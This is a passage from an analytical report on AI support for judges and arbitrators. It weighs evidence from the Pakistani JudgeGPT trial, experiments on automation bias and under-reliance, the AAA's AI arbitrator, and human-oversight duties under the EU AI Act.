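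Finally, the court statistics cannot separate the effect of the assistant from that of the course. The judges with generic training did not start until February 2025, so the 2024 figures don't measure the effect of generic training. Those figures compare judges who had the assistant, a course and the prospect of a certificate with judges who had none of these yet. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* claims that most of the gains disappear without targeted training. That is true of how much judges used the assistant, but nobody has tested whether it is true of the number of cases they resolved.

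The Decoder also argues that the gains are probably a minimum, because newer models are better than GPT-4. Newer models would probably help judges more, but researchers first have to establish the size of the original gain. The court statistics for 2025 should help, because if JudgeGPT caused the increase, districts where many judges started in September 2024 should have caught up during 2025.

### How the researchers reached $38.50

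The claim that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate. Mehmood and colleagues start with a judge who resolves 115 cases a month and add 38.5 cases, which is 9,239 divided by 20 judges and 12 months. (The match with $38.50 is a coincidence.) Eight judges with the assistant could then do the work of ten without it. Employing two fewer judges at $12,323 each would save $24,646 a year, and JudgeGPT costs $624 for the other eight. The net saving is $24,022, or $38.50 per dollar spent on JudgeGPT.

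The $624 covers computing but not the people who built the assistant, maintain it and support its users. The researchers still calculated a return of $11.80 per dollar when they assumed a cost about three times as high. The return is much more sensitive to the productivity gain. If each judge resolved only 10% more cases, a court with ten judges would still need all ten, and by this method the assistant would save nothing.

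Courts with a backlog of this size are also unlikely to dismiss judges. The researchers accept this and describe their figure as the salary value of the extra capacity, not actual budget savings. The real benefit would be shorter waits for the parties, but the trial did not measure how long cases took.

### Whether the decisions were as good

Judges can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers checked appeals and the text of judgments for signs of carelessness.

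Appeals did not increase. They averaged 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the estimated change at median exposure was a fall of 0.17, which was not significant at the 5% level. These figures cover only appeals within the district courts. Appeals to the High Courts, and any reversals that follow, can take years. Even within the district courts, a case that ended in December 2024 might not produce an appeal until 2025. The estimate also uses the same doubtful exposure measure.

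The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the intervention. For each pair, the model chose the better judgment for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning.

| Measure | Control group | Estimated change with JudgeGPT and targeted training | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text that a detector attributes to AI | 15% | +8.5 points | +0.3 to +16.7 |
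| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 |
| Later judgment preferred | 42% | +17 points | −0.3 to +34 |

The model chose the later judgment in about 59% of pairs from judges with targeted training, compared with 42% in the control group. This is encouraging but weak evidence of better writing, because the confidence interval includes zero and a joint test of both groups with JudgeGPT was not significant (p = 0.194). Readability, length, and bias related to gender or religion also did not change significantly.

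The fall in legal references deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The estimates for both groups were negative. Neither was significant by itself, but the joint test suggests that access to JudgeGPT made a difference (p = 0.037). Someone would have to read the judgments to find out whether fewer references meant tighter writing or thinner legal support.

To check the model's ratings, two Pakistani lawyers separately judged 90 of the same pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The model therefore predicts a lawyer's preference nearly as well as another lawyer does. This does not make it a good guide to whether a decision was right, because the criteria concern only the written text, and a judgment can present the facts clearly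 after getting them wrong.

A language model may also favor text that another language model has polished. The lawyers' own preferences would help test this, but the paper reports only how often they agreed with the model, not whether they preferred the AI-assisted judgments.

The choice of judgments is another weakness. Ash and Mehmood (2024) planned in the trial's original registration, *Courts of Tomorrow*, to use a random sample of 50 judgments from before the training and 50 from after it, supplied by the academy. Instead, judges submitted their own judgments as part of the course, and the quality comparison covers only 259 of the 1,559 participants. A judge who has just finished a course on writing with AI might well choose a judgment that shows what she learned, and it could look quite different from her ordinary work.

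John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, told IEEE Spectrum that judges could handle more cases more quickly, but that it was unclear whether "the quality of justice is better". He seems right about quality, but may slightly overstate the gain in speed. To measure accuracy directly, as the Los Angeles trial did, experts would have to review a random sample of judgments together with the evidence, which would be slow but possible for a few hundred cases.

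The trial also had no AI-alone arm, so it cannot show whether the judges made better decisions than JudgeGPT would have made alone. The researchers did not report how often JudgeGPT's answers were wrong. They have the chat histories and about 4,000 judgments, so they could check a sample of the answers and see which mistakes the judges caught and which ended up in their decisions.

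## Whether people can tell when the AI is wrong

The three positions on AI in court depend most on whether judges can tell when the AI is wrong. Supporters of assistance need judges to notice the AI's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone. Advocates of AI-alone decisions expect judges to do this badly, and opponents of AI in judicial reasoning fear that judges will stop trying. Most of the relevant experiments come from outside the law. In them, people catch some of the AI's mistakes, but usually too few to make up for the correct advice they reject.

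### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results and found that, on average, people assisted by AI did better than people alone, but not better than the stronger of the human or the AI alone. The results stop in mid-2023, so most of the AI systems studied are much older than today's language models.

The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the overall g of −0.23 would mean that people with AI scored an average of 2.3 points lower than the better of human or AI alone. This average loss is small, but results varied widely between experiments.

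| Experiments | g, compared with the better of human or AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the results on creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. A judge does both kinds of task when she rules on a claim and then writes her reasons, but the loss on decision tasks is more relevant to whether she reaches the right outcome.

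Arithmetic partly explains the last two rows. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If people follow the AI only some of the time, regardless of whether it is right, their assisted accuracy will fall between their unassisted accuracy and the AI's. They would then do worse than the better of the two alone, whether that was the AI or the human. But when the human was better, people improved with assistance, so they were probably using the advice selectively, as supporters of assistance hope judges can.

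*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, it again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone.

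The change from −0.23 to −0.35 could easily be chance, so it does not show that people have become worse at using AI, though it does suggest that the problem persists with language models. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work and included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe outdated models.

Conversation may help more than a one-way recommendation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and that they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. (The paper calls any gain over the human alone "synergy", which this report calls augmentation.) In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. The two datasets may differ in other ways too, but the difference could matter in court because a judge can question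 a chatbot about its answer and cannot question a risk score.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting a correct recommendation and staying wrong. To measure either, a researcher has to know what people would have decided without the AI. The simplest way to find out is to ask them for an answer before and after they see its advice.

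In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated both errors from ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Each task was a question with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was fake or an offender would be rearrested. On average, the AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with the person in about a third of cases.

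| First answers | Cases per 100 | How often the person switched to the AI's answer | Effect per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 34% | About 7 errors corrected |
| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 20% | About 3 errors added |

People gained about four correct answers per 100 cases. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have corrected 21 errors and introduced 13 new ones, for a gain of eight. On these averages, their main mistake was relying on the AI too little.

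They did have some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they accepted 34% of the correct recommendations they disagreed with and only 20% of the wrong ones. Signal detection theory expresses this ability as

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43,

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means no ability at all. By this rough calculation, someone who saw one correct and one wrong recommendation could pick the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

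A court cannot improve d′ by telling judges to trust the AI more or less. If judges trust it more, they will accept more of its correct answers, which raises k in the synergy formula, but also more of its mistakes, which lowers c. To raise one without lowering the other, judges need better information about which answers are wrong.

Researchers use a different measure when the answer is a number. Suppose a judge plans a sentence of 24 months, learns that the AI recommends 36, and settles on 30. The weight of advice is how far she moved divided by how far she could have moved:

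(30 − 24) ÷ (36 − 24) = 0.5.

A high weight on advice is not necessarily over-reliance, because moving towards good advice is sensible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards the advice they receive.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall and influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. But wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure made the errors from these reversals larger but not more frequent. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

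Low rates like these can be misleading. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and a judge who would have decided all five correctly on her own accepts its answer each time. She over-relies in only 5% of her decisions, but she misses every one of the AI's errors.

### Which errors people miss

In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the result as evidence of automation bias. The experiment is closer to checking a court file than most research on AI advice is.

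Paid online workers looked at ten tables from company reports and marked one claim about each as correct or incorrect, such as "the 2020 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The researchers wrote the claims themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether the first three claims were all correct or all incorrect, whether people who rejected a claim had to enter the correct figure, and whether the most accurate 10% would get a bonus. They scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four of the claims were wrong.

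Neither the bonus nor the first three claims made a clear difference. The extra work of having to enter the correct figure made people more reluctant to reject any claim. They accepted more wrong claims, as the safety report says, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

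People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

The type of error mattered much more than any of these factors. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. One claim was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the rules, and only 21% of people handled it correctly.

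A court clerk would probably have similar trouble. She can check the date in a summary against the contract, but she may not notice that the AI has applied the wrong limitation period.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors came from over-reliance. Some people might have misread the same tables unaided. The 31% figure is better evidence that people review poorly when they barely know the rules than that AI makes them less careful.

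Professionals may also do better than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Other studies of experts doing familiar work did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Online workers paid by the task have good reason to click through quickly, while a judge may have to defend her decision on appeal.

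### Experiments with legal decisions

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public in Spain to act as judges. The participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated the defendants, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements. Half of the participants gave their ratings before seeing the AI's, and the other half gave them afterwards.

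In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. Only 25 of the 150 people who had to confirm or change the AI's wrong rating accepted it. The published counts imply that another 67 chose "medium". Some would have chosen it anyway, but others seem to have compromised between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's rating. Counting only outright acceptance would have missed this influence.

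Judging first did not reliably improve people's final answers. When those participants then saw the AI's wrong rating, the share who were right fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly higher than the 34% in the group that had not judged first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. About 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

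This is a warning for judges who, like Birss, consult AI after reaching their own conclusions, but a judge who has written full reasons would probably be harder to move than someone who has just clicked a button. The evidence is also mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own prediction first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise theirs.

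Legal professionals seem willing to use AI advice even when they say they distrust it. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, ran three survey experiments in late 2022 with 1,019 people who had worked in policing or law, including some judges. When predicting reoffending, participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from their peers or an experienced judge. On sentence length, they followed an algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's. Many participants expressed skepticism about algorithms in their written answers. The experiments measured how much people relied on the advice, so they do not show whether people relied on it too much.

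According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Yet only 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest that officials rely on the tool too much, although they may have little to correct if most prisoners get a low rating and most low ratings are right.

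In Pennsylvania, by contrast, Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing risk tool, largely for organisational reasons. Bail judges also often override risk scores. Judges seem to under-rely on this kind of tool at least as often as they over-rely on it.

Language models could be different, since a judge who asks one a question presumably wants the answer. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a chatbot's rent calculation to undisputed documents. This is only one case, but the documents were better evidence and were already in the file.

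### Fluent explanations and quotes people can check

A language model can write plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so its explanation may not help people catch the error. In the invented example below, an AI makes 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones.

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation sounds convincing | 76 | 18 | 81% |
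| The quoted passage supports the answer | 76 | 4 | 95% |

Before reading anything, a judge should think the AI has an 80% chance of being right. A convincing explanation raises this only to 81%, because wrong answers come with convincing explanations almost as often as right ones do. If the explanation makes her much more confident, she is more likely to accept an error. A passage that supports the answer is much stronger evidence, but she has to read the passage to know whether it supports the answer.

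Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. The update's comparison is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Across 16 sets of results, Berger and colleagues found that explanations did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. In one of the studies, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with advice alone.

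Part of the reason may be that "explanation" covers different things, from a heatmap to a paragraph of argument. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone. A highlighted payment date is easy to check, but an argument that a driver took "reasonable care" mostly is not, because a judge has to think through the whole question to evaluate it.

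Polished writing can also make people less cautious. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that researchers at the University of Wollongong observed "verification drift", in which people start out careful and gradually come to trust an AI's polished answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests a reason. A human adviser may hesitate when she reaches the limits of what she knows, but a language model sounds equally confident in every field, so a user without expertise in a field has little basis for judging its advice.

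A citation helps only if the source supports the claim. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* (2024) tested legal research tools and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly asserted that a source supported it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI research tool and 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The tools dated from May 2024, and current ones probably do better. But some readers will still be reassured by a link to a real case without opening it.

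People often skip even the easiest checks, such as confirming that a case exists, which anyone with a legal database can do in a minute. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that by July 2026 one database listed 1,598 instances of lawyers and litigants submitting AI-drafted documents with invented sources.

The Los Angeles students made fewer mistakes with an assistant that quoted the file, although they still accepted some of its wrong recommendations. That trial did not test whether the quotes caused the improvement. To find out, researchers could give court attorneys the same recommendations with a quote, with a written explanation or with neither, and count how many of the wrong ones each group accepted.

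### Doctors and AI with different mistakes

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined people and AI without asking anyone to judge the AI's advice. They had five language models diagnose 2,133 written medical cases for which physicians had provided more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses. They then merged the lists with a formula that gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, with more weight for sources that had been accurate on other cases.

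Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, or groups made up of only physicians or only models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding just one physician to them improved the result. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

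People and AI can therefore make usefully different mistakes. The doctors never saw the models' answers, so they could neither over-rely on them nor reject them. The study is good evidence that people and AI have complementary knowledge, but it doesn't test whether doctors can benefit from that knowledge when they read an AI's advice.

The type of question also matters. There are many ways to get a diagnosis wrong, so a diagnosis is more likely to be right when two independent sources agree on it. But in a yes-or-no decision, two wrong answers always match. The yes-or-no tasks that Berger and colleagues studied also showed more overlap between human and AI errors, and cases the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too. When the AI was wrong and one person was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer gave a different answer from the AI only 47% of the time.

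Vito Trianni, one of the researchers on the diagnosis study, thinks the approach could work in the legal system, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The approach would suit open questions such as which precedents are relevant or which defects a file might contain. It is less promising for deciding whether to grant bail, and a judge would still have to give reasons for a result that came from a formula.

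### As AI errors become rarer

As an AI improves, its remaining mistakes may also become harder to see. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of visible errors, such as a wrong date, and 31% of errors in applying a rule, which are roughly the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If an AI makes 50 errors of each kind, reviewers catch about 56 of the 100. If a later version makes only 5 visible errors and 20 errors in applying a rule, they catch about 10 of the 25. The share they catch falls from 56% to 41%, even though they are just as skilled as before.

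This example assumes that developers fix the visible errors first. They may well do so, because automatic checks can find a wrong digit or an invented case more easily than a misapplied legal standard.

A judge's suspicions also become less reliable as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose she suspects 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then in 1,000 recommendations she suspects 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones, so her suspicion is justified 64% of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, she suspects 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 98 of the 980 right ones, so her suspicion is justified only 12.5% of the time.

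With the better AI, the judge should treat a suspicion as a reason to look more closely and override the AI only if she finds a specific mistake. But about seven times out of eight, she will find no mistake. It would be natural for her to stop checking after a few months, especially with a long list of cases waiting.

The experiments so far are a poor guide to this situation because their AI was often wrong. It erred in a third of Agudo and colleagues' cases and in more than half of the tables that Beck and colleagues scored. People who see that many mistakes have good reason to stay alert. Most participants also worked only briefly, while a court attorney might review thousands of cases a year.

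The Wollongong study suggests that trust grows with use, but a sentencing tool's influence in Virginia declined over the years. The two tools are so different that neither result predicts how judges would treat a highly accurate language model. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning court staff to assistants with error rates of, say, 20%, 5% and 1%, and following them for several months as they review old files with known answers. At a 1% error rate, each person would have to review 5,000 recommendations to encounter about 50 mistakes, which helps explain why researchers usually choose a higher rate.

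## Which cases, work procedures and safeguards suit AI support

A court that adopts an AI tool has to decide which cases to use it for, when the judge should see its advice, and how to find out whether the tool is doing harm. These choices may matter as much as the tool, because telling people to check everything is not enough. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material.

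### Sorting cases into routes

If AI is to check routine matters while judges reason through complex ones, a court needs a way to tell the two apart. The size of a case is a poor guide, because a $500 claim can depend on which of two witnesses is lying, and a huge commercial case can contain thousands of invoices that software can match to payments. A court should therefore sort the issues within a case by how quickly a person could check the AI's answer.

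Somebody also has to sort the cases. If the software does it, one mistake can lead to another, since a program that misses signs of a forged signature will probably also classify the case as routine. A court can reduce this risk by letting reviewers move a case to the full route with one click and no written justification. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra work. The court can also send a few randomly chosen routine cases to a judge who works without AI.

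Consent is another way to choose which cases suit AI support. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organisation that administers disputes outside the courts, uses its AI system only if both parties agree. People who agreed to the use of AI have less reason to complain that they didn't get a purely human decision. But courts can't rely on consent in debt cases where the defendant never responds.

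### Showing advice only where it helps

A court can also be selective about the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County bail trial to work out when the judge should see the PSA risk score. For each type of case, they estimated

change in loss = change in wrongful releases + w × change in unnecessary bail,

where each change is the rate with the PSA minus the rate without it, and w is again the relative weight of unnecessary bail. The court should show the PSA only where the result is negative.

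If researchers compare enough types of case, the PSA will seem to help in some of them by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore considered only simple rules for when to show it to judges. For example, a rule that shows the PSA at one level of risk must also show it at every higher level. When they weighted both errors equally, the best rule they found showed judges the PSA only for defendants who had the violence flag and fairly high scores for missing court and new crime.

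This rule would prevent about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing the PSA, but that small gain could easily be due to chance. The published counts imply that 303 of the 1,891 people had the flag, so the rule would cover at most 16% of cases. To prevent one error per 100 cases overall, the PSA would have to prevent at least six per 100 in this group. By a rough calculation, the standard error for a group of that size is about nine per 100.

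Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked when the judge should simply follow the recommendation. Under their rule, she follows the PSA only if it would still outperform her in the worst case that the missing outcomes allow. This again limited the PSA to people with many risk factors, and the gain was about four fewer errors per 1,000 cases. The method treats the judge as the default, so she decides when the evidence is weak. That is reasonable where the law requires a human decision, but an advocate of AI judging could ask why the judge doesn't have to meet the same test.

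Selective display may also work differently in practice than in the trial. When the judge in Dane County received no score, it meant only that the computer had assigned the case to the group without scores. Under a selective rule, a missing score would mean that the person was not in the high-risk group. The judge would soon learn this, and would then be getting a kind of advice in every case. A court would have to test the selective rule before relying on the estimate.

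The method could be more useful for document checks, where advice has larger effects. In Los Angeles, the assistant's advice on the amount requested barely changed overall accuracy, but it helped students catch more of the wrong amounts. A court that cares most about inflated judgments should therefore show this advice, even though a court that looked only at accuracy might hide it.

### Who forms a view first

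Some judges, like Birss, want to reach their own view before they consult AI, and Quebec's checklist encourages this. But in experiments by Agudo and colleagues, judging first did not reliably protect people from wrong advice.

A better argument for recording a judge's first view may be that it lets the court measure the AI's influence. Suppose a judge's final decisions match the AI's recommendations in 190 of 200 cases. She may have reached nearly all of those decisions on her own, or she may have deferred to the AI in many of them. If her recorded first view differed from the AI's in 40 cases, she must have switched to its answer in at least 30. Experts could then review those cases to find out how often she was right to switch.

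The drawback is that a judge who has to read the whole file before she sees the AI's work saves very little time. It would be pointless to make a court attorney search 55 pages for a payment date before showing her the highlighted line. A sensible compromise is to let the AI find the evidence first but let the person draw the first conclusion. For example, the Los Angeles assistant could show its quotes, wait for the attorney to mark the requirement as satisfied or not, and only then show its recommendation. This would add a few seconds per requirement and would be easy to test against the current design.

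### A routine example: a dispute decided on documents

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. It trained the system on more than 1,500 real construction awards, according to *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The system now also handles commercial disputes.

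In a hypothetical case, a subcontractor finishes a plastering job three weeks late, and the builder deducts $12,000 from the payment. The contract allows the deduction only if the builder gave written notice within seven days of the missed deadline. The subcontractor says he never got notice.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), he pays $2,500 to file his claim. The two sides then submit their arguments and documents in turn, usually with ten business days for each step. The AI summarises these submissions, and each side can correct the summaries. For example, if the AI has overlooked an email in which the builder gave notice, the builder can point this out.

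Letting the parties submit corrections is probably the procedure's best safeguard, because omissions are the errors an outside reviewer is least likely to find. The parties know what they filed and have a strong reason to look for anything missing. The safeguard fails when one side stays silent, because the case then goes ahead without that side's corrections.

A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) list, then takes over. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page describes three points at which the arbitrator can step in. She edits the AI's summary of the key issues, comments on its analysis of each issue, and then receives a draft award with reasons, any part of which she can approve, edit or rewrite. The draft becomes her award when she signs it.

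The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft. If the AI wrongly concludes that an email does not count as written notice, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final. Afterwards, the parties can ask her to fix clerical errors and miscalculations, but she can't reconsider the decision.

The AAA's rules and web page differ on how much the AI decides. Under the rules, the parties agree to let it "make a preliminary decision in the case", while the web page describes it as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries. Both leave the final decision to a person, but the rules describe what she is reviewing more accurately, because the AI has already proposed a winner and a reason by the time she considers the award. In the plastering case, she could protect herself by taking a few minutes to read the notice clause and the email and write down her answer before she opens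 the draft.

According to the AAA, the system resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%. The AAA page with these figures has none on accuracy or on how often arbitrators change the AI's draft. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. A rate of changes near zero would be a good reason to check whether arbitrators were reviewing drafts carefully, though a low rate would not prove that they were careless. The parties can't easily investigate this, because the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator to testify about the case.

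### A complex example: two witnesses who contradict each other

In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) answered "Not yet" when asked in October 2025 whether the system was suitable for complex or subjective cases. Another AAA article, *The AI Arbitrator*, argues that without live witnesses there is no concern about AI deciding who is credible. This seems slightly too strong, because written statements can contradict each other too. If a subcontractor's statement described a phone call in which the builder agreed to a later deadline, and the builder's statement denied it, somebody would have to decide whom to believe. The AAA can remove cases that do not fit the system, and this would be a good one to remove.

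Suppose a court has to decide a similar question at a hearing. A warehouse worker says that her supervisor fired her for reporting a broken forklift. The supervisor says he had already decided to fire her for lateness. They were alone when he fired her.

The court could still use AI to transcribe the hearing, build a timeline from the shift records, and find every earlier statement that either witness made about the meeting, with a link to each one. The judge can check all of this against the sources. She should get it before the hearing ends, because a witness deserves a chance to explain an apparent contradiction. The software should search both witnesses' statements equally thoroughly, since a list of only the worker's inconsistencies would be accurate but unfair.

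The AI should not rate how truthful the witnesses are. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, argues that judging credibility takes uniquely human judgment. Judges may be worse at this than the firm assumes, but a court has no easy way to show that software is better, because in most disputes nobody learns for certain who was telling the truth. Volokh's proposal to test programs on recorded testimony where the truth is known would help. Until a program passes such a test, its rating could influence the judge without giving her anything she can check.

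After the hearing, the judge should write down whom she believes and why before she asks the AI anything else about the case. She could then ask it whether her reasons overlook any evidence. If the AI points to a shift record showing that the worker was on time all month, she can check it and reconsider. If the AI only tells her that the supervisor sounded more consistent, she has little reason to change her mind.

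### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if courts use it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Similar uses in arbitration are also high-risk, but purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, is not. The Act also exempts some narrow uses, including AI that only improves work a person has already completed, so an EU judge who used AI as Birss does might fall outside the high-risk rules.

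The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this group of uses, so courts have about a year to prepare.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore or override that output. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, such as a court, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

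Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of the problem. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the court controls each judge's caseload and time. A provider might formally satisfy the duty with a warning not to trust the system too much, but that would do little to help an attorney who has four minutes per case. They think the better reading of the Act requires measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that courts share the duty for the causes they control.

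The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that the judge over-relied on the AI, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to depend on experts who examine the working conditions. An expert might notice that a judge approved 40 recommendations in ten minutes. Enforcement is even harder in legal proceedings, because the only way to test whether a decision was right is to hold another proceeding, such as an appeal.

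This last objection is strongest for cases like the warehouse dispute. For document checks, experts can establish whether a file contains a valid declaration. A court could therefore add old files with known AI errors to the workload and count how many of the errors its staff catch. If a control group reviewed the same files without AI, the difference between the groups would measure over-reliance quite directly.

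A more serious weakness may be that the Act names only the error of relying too much on AI advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this could encourage providers to design systems that make people reject too much advice. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people already lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. A warning that lowered their trust in all advice equally could therefore make their decisions worse. Training may also fail to help judges tell correct advice from wrong advice. In Pakistan, it changed how judges used their assistant, but the trial did not measure whether they caught more of its mistakes.

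### Testing a tool before buying it

Courts comparing tools will find little independent information. Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue in *There is no free benchmark* that the public knows very little about how well commercial legal AI performs, and even less about how well people perform with it. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing systems. Its builders must choose which tasks, examples, measures and products to include, how to run the systems and how much to publish, and each choice can change the result.

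Researchers reported a 33% hallucination rate for Westlaw's research tool. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Both figures could be right if the two tests used different questions, but nobody outside the company can check because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a test of whether one case had explicitly overruled another, but that test is so easy that programs that only count words get almost everything right.

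Guha and colleagues compare the groups that could run better tests, and find a problem with each.

| Who runs the test | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell the tools | Money and technical skill | Can pick tasks that favor their own product |
| Law firms and other buyers | Know how people use the tools | Compete with one another, so they keep results private |
| Academics | Independence and technical skill | Little money and often no access to the tools |
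| Public bodies | A duty to serve everyone | Little technical expertise |

If there were enough funding, Guha and colleagues would prefer an independent institution that regularly tests many products. Their model is the US government's face recognition tests, which began in 1994 and use private data so that companies can't train their systems on the answers. If there is less funding, they suggest a consortium of the different groups, or small grants to test the tools that matter most to people without lawyers.

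Courts can share results more easily than law firms because they don't compete for clients. If a Los Angeles court tests an assistant and finds that it fails to notice when lawsuits are filed late, the court loses nothing by telling its counterpart in San Diego. Most courts lack the technical skill to run such tests alone, but they can work with researchers, as courts in Los Angeles and Colorado did.

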